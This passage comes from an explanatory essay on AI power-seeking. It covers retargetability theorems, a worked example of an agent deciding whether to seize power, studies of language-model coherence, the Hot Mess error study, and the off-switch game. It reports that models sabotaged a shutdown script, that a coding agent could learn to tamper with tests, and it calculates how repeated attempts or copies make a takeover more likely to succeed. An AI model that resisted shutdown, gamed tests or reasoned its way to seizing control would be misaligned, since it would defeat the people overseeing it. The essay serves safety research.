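| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Even an agent that always picks the worst outcome survives in four of the six cases.

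The averages agree because each rule depends only on the utilities, not on which outcomes they belong to. Death, the apple and the cherry each have every utility equally often across the six cases, so each rule picks each outcome a third of the time on average. Pac-Man has to be alive for two of the three outcomes, so he survives two-thirds of the time on average under every rule. If there were 500 kinds of fruit, he would survive 500 times out of 501 on average under all four rules.

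The general result relies on a property called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favours the first set, we can make it favour the second by rearranging a parameter such as its utility function. The proof is a counting argument, shown here for the maximizer:

1. List the utility functions that make the agent favour death. There are two, (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5).
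2. Rearrange each one so that the agent favours survival. Swapping the utilities of death and the apple turns (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0), and swapping those of death and the cherry turns it into (0, 5, 10). The same two swaps turn (10, 0, 5) into (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10).
3. Check that no two of the results are the same. All four differ, so at least twice as many utility functions favour survival as favour death.

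If *n* rearrangements work instead of two, at least *n* times as many utility functions favour the larger set.

This proof doesn't require the agent to choose well. Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for maximizers, minimizers, satisficers and softmax choosers. They also prove it for agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and for quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of their options. More generally, the result holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options.

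Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking result does not hold for what they call a stubborn agent, which chooses death whatever its utility function. Rearranging its utilities does not change its choice, so the counting argument does not apply. The stubborn agent does not tend to seek power because it ignores its goal, which would also make it useless for most work. Developers want systems they can direct to many tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms become more retargetable as they improve.

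"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as an example. The player collects treasure from a series of dangerous rooms. An early deep-learning algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could direct it to treasure elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, can explore widely enough that changing the reward for a sword or a key should change where it ends up. A bounded agent may therefore pass up power only because it can't yet find the options that power would give it, and that kind of safety disappears as the agent becomes more capable.

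### What the count leaves out

The random chooser survives two thirds of the time, although survival plays no part in its choice. By the theorem's measure, its tendency to survive is even stronger than the maximizer's, because it is more likely to survive than to die under all six utility functions, compared with four for the maximizer. The theorem counts options but doesn't measure how hard an agent would work to keep them.

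The individual rows of the table show more of a difference. When death is worth 0, the maximizer always survives and the random chooser still dies a third of the time. The random chooser is also more competent than its name suggests, because it picks a destination at random and then reaches it without error. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen place, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. (Whether an erratic system could carry out a long plan is a separate question.)

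The count also depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, then under most reward functions, going there is better than staying in the outside world. We could do the same to Pac-Man by treating death as ten different "game over" screens. Two of the twelve outcomes would then have fruit, and the average chance of survival would fall from 2/3 to 1/6.

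If the theorem predicts behaviour, Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe. More plausibly, a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are nearly the same and value them about equally. In that case, the number of states in a region is a poor guide to whether the agent will go there, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

Thorstad also objects that some utility functions are much more likely than others. Someone who meets an old woman at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Adding crimes to the list increases the number of rearranged utility functions that favour a crime, but doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues accept that their "most" gives every rearrangement equal weight, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. So the 2/3 is not the probability that a real AI will protect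 itself. To estimate that, we would need to know which goals training tends to produce, and the theorem takes the goals as given.

Turner later had doubts about applying the theorems to trained systems, and came to regard the focus on optimal policies as a mistake. The first theorem shuffles the reward function and assumes that the agent maximizes it. But, as Levine warns, a trained agent often does not adopt its reward as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli include a version of this caveat. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan by consulting an internal goal, but this does not settle which systems do so.

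Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close part of this gap in 2023. They assumed that training gives an agent some goal consistent with its training rewards, and argued that such an agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark notes in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that their result is analytic, not experimental, and that it replaces the assumption of optimality with an assumption about what the agent learns.

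### A bias and not a guarantee

Gallow asks what instrumental rationality would lead an agent to do if we knew nothing about its desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who always maximizes expected utility and whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires. For any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more acts, some become more likely choices than others, but each act still has at least a 25% chance of being chosen when there are three, and at least a 12.5% chance when there are four.

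Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that give her more choices later. The first bias arises because a gamble's expected utility is an average, and averages are less extreme than the things they average. Suppose one act leads to a known outcome and each of two others is a coin toss between two further outcomes. If we draw each outcome's utility from the same bell curve, Sia picks the certain act about 36.6% of the time and each gamble about 31.7%. The certain act is also the most likely of the three to be the worst.

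These biases only partly match Bostrom's list. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or better cognition, and points out that Sia might find her future less predictable if she improved her own mind. A preference for having more choices later can favour survival, as in Pac-Man, but it need not favour getting rid of people. Gallow argues, according to Thorstad, that disempowering humans could reduce Sia's options by leaving her fewer agents to interact with.

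The bias toward keeping one's desires has exceptions too. Gallow describes an agent that wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button would make it want to press the other. The agent can best achieve its goal by changing that goal. Southan, Ward and Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

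Gallow's results are weaker than those of Turner and colleagues partly because Sia, the agent in his model, can care about how she gets what she wants. In a simpler model, taking over a laboratory and asking for its help might lead to the same outcome, a cure, so the agent has no reason to prefer asking. Gallow's model treats these as different outcomes, and Sia may strongly prefer one of them. This is more realistic about what an agent could want. But drawing desires at random gives strange preferences about methods as much weight as ordinary goals, and developers mostly train systems to achieve results.

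Clark argues that an AI can have a reason to weaken human control, without assuming that its goal is drawn at random. If an AI needs to keep running to achieve its goal, the chance that people will shut it down or change its goal lowers how much it can expect to achieve. This holds whether the goal involves paperclips or medicine, provided that the AI treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. Clark explicitly assumes the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the argument does not cover agents with preferential gaps, like the one Thornley proposes. Clark also concedes that we cannot predict what the AI will do if we know only the direction of an incentive and not its size.

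### When near-absolute power is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify when the incentive to seek power would be large. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it could bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first position. If the first position's set is larger in every direction, as it might be with more money or computing power, the agent is almost certain to choose that position. Both results assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, although Tarsney is skeptical of the coherence arguments for expecting agents to do so.

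Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, unless we know more about an agent's goals, no measure of power can both rank all of its options and predict which of any two it is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent can have either a shield or a lever. The shield removes one outcome the agent picks and makes the other three equally likely. The lever raises one outcome the agent picks to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

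| | Shield | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the shield, because it only needs to avoid one bad result, while an agent that is hard to please wants the lever. Neither tool gives more power than the other for agents in general.

The ambiguity disappears with absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected utility maximizer would rather be in any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour better when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-total control, and less well in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful have rivals and pursuing power is risky. The prediction also may not hold if the AI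 already has very good prospects without power, or if seizing power would require it to give up too much.

This result requires less rationality than Tarsney's framework assumes, as long as the agent is certain to get the power and gives up nothing to get it. An agent with a favourite outcome has reason to accept a guarantee of it, whether or not it handles gambles as expected utility theory recommends. It only has to trust itself to use the power well. The rest of expected utility theory matters when the agent could fail, because it then has to weigh the possible gain against the risk.

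### What happens when seizing power has a cost?

Suppose an AI can keep working as instructed, which achieves its goal to a degree of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, or try to seize control. The attempt has a 0.8 probability of success, which would raise the score to 1. If the attempt fails, the operators shut the AI down and the score is 0.

| Agent | Value of working as instructed | Value of trying to seize power | Choice |
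|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer with one goal | 0.6 | 0.8 | Seizes power |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 that checks its current course first | 0.6, which is enough | Never considered | Keeps working |
| Maximizer that also values human control, at 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | Keeps working |
| Agent with a rule against seizing power | 0.6 | Forbidden | Keeps working |
| Ideologue whose cause gets only 0.05 under human control | 0.05 | 0.8 | Seizes power |

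The single-goal maximizer seizes power only because its chance of success is high enough to make the attempt worth more than what it already has. If the chance fell to 50%, it would keep working. But when a goal has no natural limit, what the AI already has is worth little compared with what it could gain. If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and expects a million from its factory and a trillion from controlling the world, it should try to seize power at any chance of success better than one in a million.

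Whether a satisficer tries to seize power depends on how it chooses among adequate options. Simon's satisficer takes the first one it finds, so if it considers its current job first, it keeps that job. The satisficer in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem picks at random among all adequate options. Both options in the table pass the threshold, so that satisficer would try to seize power half the time. If 99 of 100 adequate plans involved seizing power, it would try 99% of the time. Either satisficer would also have a reason to seize power if its job stopped meeting the threshold, for example because someone cut its budget.

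The maximizer that values human control is just as rational as the one that seizes power, but it reaches the opposite decision because of that additional value. This is a numerical version of Thorstad's bank example. The maximizer could still seize power if more power kept producing more of what it wants. If it values human control as much as 1,000 units of its other goal, it will disempower humanity once it expects to gain more than 1,000 units by doing so. Thorstad calls this rapid swamping, and argues that existing examples of misaligned AI fall far short of showing it. But those examples, which include a simulated agent that collected keys when it should have opened chests, mostly come from simple systems, so they are weak evidence of how a much more capable AI would weigh its goals.

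Which human interests the AI values also matters. An AI that cares about human welfare might take control without hurting most people. Clark points out that only a small part of the population can switch an AI off or change its goal. If the AI adds up welfare over everyone, manipulating or sidelining that small group reduces the total very little. Valuing people's welfare is therefore a weaker protection than valuing their ability to overrule the AI.

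No gain can justify breaking an absolute rule against seizing power. Tarsney allows that an agent might have an aversion to power strong enough to override any benefit. He adds that if we know nothing about an AI's preferences, we have no reason to think an aversion to power is more likely than an attraction to it, so developers would have to build the aversion in. The AI would also have to recognize when it is about to break the rule. Few plans include "seize power" as a single step. A bounded agent might buy one data centre after another without realizing that the purchases add up to seizing power, so better reasoning would make it safer.

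Noise can also make a restrained agent dangerous. The maximizer that values human control never tries to seize power, because it values working at 0.6 and seizing power at 0.5. If it instead chooses by softmax with β = 5, it tries to seize power about 38% of the time on any one occasion, and the chance that it tries at least once in ten occasions is more than 99%. For the single-goal maximizer, the same noise reduces the chance of an attempt on each occasion from 100% to 73%, so an attempt is still very likely if the occasion recurs.

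The ideologue follows the same decision rule as the single-goal maximizer but has much less to lose. At a 10% chance of success, the maximizer keeps working and the ideologue tries to seize power, because 0.1 is more than 0.05. This depends on the ideology, since a cause that forbids domination would have the same effect as the rule against seizing power. An ideologue that shields its beliefs from evidence might also be sure of success when its real chance is 1%. It would probably try too early and fail, which would at least warn people. An agent with the same cause but accurate beliefs could see that its chances were improving and cooperate until they were good.

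## How coherent are today's AI systems, and is an incoherent system safer?

The coherence argument predicts that AI systems will become more consistent as they become more capable. Researchers can test this on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, by giving a model the same choice many times and comparing its answers. In these experiments, a model "prefers" an option if it chooses it more often than the alternative, whether or not it has feelings about the options.

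### Do models choose as if they had a utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using pairs from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

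They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with its own average μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the formula gives Φ(1), so the language model should choose the better one 84% of the time. If the fitted curves also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fit, a single set of utilities summarizes the model's choices well.

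The fit improved steadily as models became larger and more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one with the pizzas. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

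These results support the coherence argument's conclusion but not its reasoning, because nobody had exploited the models with money pumps. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities resemble one another, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. Models might become consistent by learning similar things from similar text, without any pressure to avoid losses.

The "A or B" format could also make a model appear to have preferences it lacks, as it can with human raters, because a trivial association may decide the answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added a neutral option to such questions, and GPT-4o chose it every time.

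In most of these experiments, the choice has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. For example, a model might choose between sorting a short list and sorting one twice as long, then have to sort the list it chose. More capable models again had fewer preference cycles and stronger preferences. They were also more averse to tedium, choosing the short version more often for dull tasks such as sorting than for creative ones such as inventing metaphors.

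A utility function can fit a fixed list of choices and still fail on new ones. For example, a model that prefers a drug that eases a disease to some unrelated benefit should also prefer a drug that cures the disease to that benefit. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time when it answered immediately and 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions, with 54.1% and 74.3%. Reasoning first helped every GPT-5.4 model they tested. The test is strict, since one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, but the results don't suggest that size alone makes preferences coherent.

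Models choose more coherently when the options are described by a few numbers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve open and frontier models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected any that was worse on both counts. But moving an investment within the list could change how strongly a model favoured it, and so could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the other two. These changes rarely altered the ranking, so they mattered mainly when two options were almost equally attractive.

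### One ranking or several?

Mazeika and colleagues' method treats a model's inconsistencies as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this assumption on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). The models compared city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people a runaway car might hit.

Suppose a model has one ranking plus random noise that affects every option in the same way. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time, because A and C are further apart in the ranking. All seven models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive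 before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

The test does not quite refute Mazeika and colleagues' model, which allows more noise for some outcomes than for others. Suppose A and B are equally good on average, but A's utility varies widely while B's and C's hardly vary. An AI system could then choose B over C almost every time but A over C only slightly more than half the time. However, unequal noise cannot produce a complete cycle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

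Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones for different answers. Combining the answers can then produce a cycle, as majority voting did in the divided cabinet. On the runaway-car dilemmas, they measured the equivalent of one ranking in Gemma 4 31B, almost five in DeepSeek-R1 14B, and about 2.6 in data from many different people. The number also varied by subject, with Gemma 4 31B having about three rankings for jokes.

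Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for this explanation. They asked five widely used models which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of violations for each model. Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking, in the loose sense that the model's more frequent choices contained no cycle. Only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking or the pattern of cycles in 26 of 30 cases.

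When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a neat moral ranking. Averaging had created that order, which matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Any study that pools answers before checking them for consistency risks the same error. But Wasson and colleagues measured the answers the models were about to give before any reasoning, and Ajayi and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning would have made those answers more coherent.

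A model's preferences also change with its task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) draws on 1.2 million choices by five models and finds that preferences shift substantially between contexts such as writing a news article and writing a video script. A utility function fitted in one context may therefore predict choices poorly in another.

Some apparent inconsistency comes from ambiguous instructions. Graham and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of problems. The sabotage looked like self-preservation, but it largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. Before that clarification, models had interpreted the instruction differently in different runs.

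To avoid this problem, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had a clear answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each question 20 times and had another AI sort the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question on average, where 1 is perfect consistency. A model that other researchers had made misaligned by training it to write insecure code took about 2.4. It also gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times to describe itself. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for a dangerous AI, but these models may poorly represent one that pursues a bad goal consistently.

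The best current models rarely contradict themselves on clear and important questions. They are much less stable when forced to rank unfamiliar things, about which people might not have settled preferences either.

### Do these preferences affect behaviour?

Even a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes might have no effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and government policies. In the first three areas, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved in different groups. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

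The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that the sponsor would fund a specific outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman compared pairs of entries by the same model on the same task. For one entry, the promised outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and for the other, it came from the bottom third. A panel of three AI judges chose the better entry without seeing the promised outcomes.

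If the preferences had motivated the models, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won most of the time. With ties excluded and tasks weighted equally, they won 51.2% of the 8,400 comparisons (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit.

Zhou and Ackerman also changed other parts of the prompt, to check that the models could do better and that the judges would notice.

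| First version | Second version | How often the first version won |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranks high | Promises an outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not | 76.8% |
| Tells the model it is "world-class" | Tells the model it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promises money to a harmful cause | Mentions no sponsor or cause | 40.5% |

Urging the models to do their best improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the tasks left room for improvement. The entries also became longer and used a richer vocabulary. The models' work got worse when success would have funded something harmful, so they don't simply ignore what the sponsor promises.

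The preferences could still be real. A model may not believe that a sponsor exists, or its training may have taught it to work equally hard for any harmless cause, which is what most developers would want. Wang and colleagues' models also acted on their preferences in one respect, because they did the tasks they had chosen. The two results are compatible if preferences influence which task a model picks but not how well it does the task. (This gap also matters for proposals to pay AI systems for cooperating.)

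The result weakens one kind of evidence for the argument about power-seeking. Finding that a model values lives in one country more than in another does not show that it will work toward a goal based on that preference. The model may have other goals, though, and the 76.8% figure suggests looking for them in how it responds to instructions, since a one-sentence instruction changed its behaviour far more than an outcome it had ranked near the top.

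### What the Hot Mess study measured

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a model that is a "hot mess" should fail in many different ways. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. They define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

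error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction. For multiple-choice questions, Graham and colleagues show that the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that differ from the correct answer. If a model answers a question nine times and gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once, its score is 1/8. If it gives the right answer four times, one wrong answer three times and another wrong answer twice, its score is 5/5, or 1.

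Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and safety questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

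The clearest finding is that, on every task, the models' errors were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were still more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In the imitation task, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal before they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

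### Does the evidence support that conclusion?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post by RobertM, objects that error-incoherence is a ratio. An AI that almost never fails could score close to 1 if its few failures were random. It would be incoherent by this measure but could still carry out a dangerous plan very well. In the comments, the "Hot Mess" paper's authors accept that the word "coherence" caused confusion, and one suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also agree that some of the writing exaggerated what the results mean for superintelligence. But they maintain that random failures would be better than consistent ones, because separate copies of the AI would be less likely to pursue the same unintended goal.

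The ratio can also rise when a model becomes more consistent. Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 40 | 5 |
| Other questions | 60, right 8 times in 10 | 95, right 9 times in 10 |
| Wrong answers | 400 + 120 = 520 | 50 + 95 = 145 |
| Answers that differ from the model's usual one | 120 | 95 |
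| Error-incoherence | 0.23 | 0.66 |

The large model makes fewer mistakes and changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is almost three times as high, because it has eliminated most of its consistent mistakes.

Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the trend with size. They reanalysed the study's data on three families of open models using four other measures, including how often two attempts at the same question give different answers. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, so the larger models were more consistent even where their error-incoherence was higher.

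The finding about length holds up better, because the ratio rose even though models make more consistent mistakes on hard questions, which would tend to lower it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the comparison within each question. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, so the extra variety might come from the question and not from the model. Controlling how long a model reasons would help to separate these explanations. Hägele and colleagues partly did this by giving models larger reasoning budgets, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model but one.

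The models in the study are now old. Graham and colleagues tested sixteen models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, and the newer ones rarely contradicted themselves. But short, clear questions don't test whether a model stays consistent through hours of work, where the Hot Mess study would predict inconsistency.

### Would errors stop a dangerous plan?

Suppose an AI tries to carry out a harmful plan with 200 steps, each of which it gets right 99% of the time. If one mistake ruins the plan, its chance of success is

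0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or 13%. The same noise that spoils useful work would usually spoil the plan, so this is the best case for thinking that an incoherent AI is safer.

The conclusion changes if the AI can correct itself. If it repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand goes permanently wrong, and the chance of success rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. Hägele and colleagues point out that many real-world actions cannot be undone. That limits repairs, but an AI can check a plan before acting on it, or test code on a private copy of a system. A plan may also succeed even if one of its steps fails.

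The AI might also get more than one attempt. With a 13% chance each time, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 76% of the time. If each failure has a 50% chance of alerting people who then stop the AI for good, its chance of ever succeeding falls to about 24%, even if it would otherwise keep trying indefinitely. How much an AI's mistakes protect us therefore depends heavily on whether anyone notices them.

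Copies of an AI can also correct one another. Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from the same model and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If each copy of an AI chose a harmful option 60% of the time and a harmless one 40% of the time, a single copy would look erratic, but the majority of 101 copies voting independently would choose the harmful option about 98% of the time. Combining answers reinforces a good tendency in the same way, which is why developers use it to make systems more reliable.

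### Accidents at scale

An AI with no stable goal could not plan a takeover, which may need hundreds of correct steps, but it could still cause regular accidents, because a single mistake may be enough to cause one. If AI systems carried out a billion tasks a day and one in a million included a harmful act, there would be 1,000 harmful acts a day. Most might be small, such as a deleted file or a payment to the wrong account, but nothing in this calculation limits how bad they could be.

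*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another forum post, argues that such accidents are currently a more pressing danger than scheming. It distinguishes an agent that loses track of a safety instruction during a long task, one that never checks for a danger it could have found, and one that understands the danger and goes ahead anyway. The author expects lost instructions to explain most of the incoherence in the Hot Mess data, and proposes testing this by repeating the instruction just before the risky action to see whether the agent follows it. If the author is right, many accidents have little to do with the AI's values, and better memory or a well-timed reminder would prevent them.

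The danger also depends on how the average of 1,000 harmful acts a day is spread over time. If the acts are independent, the number will be close to 1,000 every day, and insurers, courts and repair teams can prepare for it. But copies of the same model share the same weaknesses. If a common input or a faulty update triggers a million harmful acts on one day in 1,000, and nothing goes wrong on the other days, the average is the same, but the failures could overwhelm the people who have to deal with them.

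Correlated errors also weaken automatic checks. If a second AI reviews every task and independently misses 1% of the 1,000 harmful acts a day, 10 get through. If it shares the first AI's blind spots and misses half of them, 500 get through. Using a reviewer from a different company may not solve this, because Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

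High error-incoherence makes copies of a model less likely to fail together. Asking one model the same question many times is much like asking many copies once, so a high score means that copies given the same problem tend to make different mistakes. Reviewers can then catch more errors by comparing the copies' answers. But the improvement in Graham and colleagues' measures implies that copies of larger models agree more often, which makes them more reliable overall but also more likely to share the mistakes that remain.

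### Does training for long tasks select for coherence?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI testing organization METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model is expected to complete half the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours in 2026. That was near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so it is a minimum for the best systems of late 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis from early 2026, estimates that horizons were doubling every three and a half months, but warns that the tasks cover only coding, which AI companies prioritize.

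A long horizon at 50% does not mean high reliability. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as

horizon(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Taking β = 1 for illustration, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. If a harmful plan allows only one attempt, the 99% figure is the more relevant one. If failures are cheap and go unnoticed, the 50% figure may be enough.

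Even so, longer tasks require a lower rate of uncorrected errors. To finish a task with 200 essential steps half the time, an agent can have at most a 0.35% chance of failing permanently at each step. For 2,000 steps, the limit is 0.035%. RobertM and several commenters argue that companies are training for coherence directly, since they want agents that can keep working toward a distant result. One of the study's authors replies that companies are reducing the total number of errors and have no particular reason to change the split between bias and variance. On this view, future agents will fail less often, but we can't assume that their remaining failures will be consistent.

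Both sides may be right, because they mean different things by coherence. An agent that finishes a week of work must be good at pursuing a goal for a week, whatever its rare failures look like. The power-seeking argument depends on that ability. The split matters for the narrower question of whether the agent will pursue a goal nobody intended.

Training also tends to remove random mistakes, because they lower an agent's score, but a wrong goal lowers the score only if it leads to worse results on the training tasks. If a developer rewards a coding agent for passing tests and the agent learns to tamper with the tests, further training would make it tamper more reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect that if the training objective is badly specified, the difference between that objective and what the designers wanted will come to account for most of the error as variance and other kinds of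 bias shrink. They could not observe this in their study because its tasks had clear correct answers.

An agent can also be coherent within each task without keeping any goal from one task to the next. Training on long tasks rewards consistency until the task ends, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* suggests that a model's preferences depend partly on its current task. Like the erratic system that adopts a new goal each morning, such an agent would have little reason to build up power over months, though its users would choose its goals. But sixteen hours of competent work could do serious damage if a user assigned a harmful goal or the agent misunderstood a harmless one. Goals can also persist for longer when developers give agents lasting memories and open-ended assignments.

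## What do arguments for human oversight assume about the human and the machine?

An AI that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off. One proposed remedy is to make the AI unsure of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a machine that tries to give a person what that person wants, without knowing exactly what that is. The paper proves that the machine benefits from letting the person decide whether to switch it off, provided that the person is rational. This reassuring conclusion depends on idealizing both the person and the machine as rational.

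### The off-switch game

The machine is considering an act whose value to the person is U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational person allows the act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. The machine doesn't know U and has to compare averages:

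E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side of the inequality is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the machine's best choice on its own. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least the average of U and at least 0. If the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, waiting is strictly better.

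Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Deferring to a person who judges perfectly has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person stops the act in the bad cases.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

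0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.2 × ε × 10 = 8 − 10ε

and the machine should defer only if ε is below 0.2. The limit depends on how confident the machine is and on what could go wrong:

| What the machine believes about the act | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Defers if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with probability 0.8, −10 with probability 0.2 | 6 | 8 − 10ε | 20% |
| +10 with probability 0.99, −10 with probability 0.01 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10ε | 1% |
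| +10 with probability 0.99, −500 with probability 0.01 | 4.9 | 9.9 − 14.9ε | 34% |

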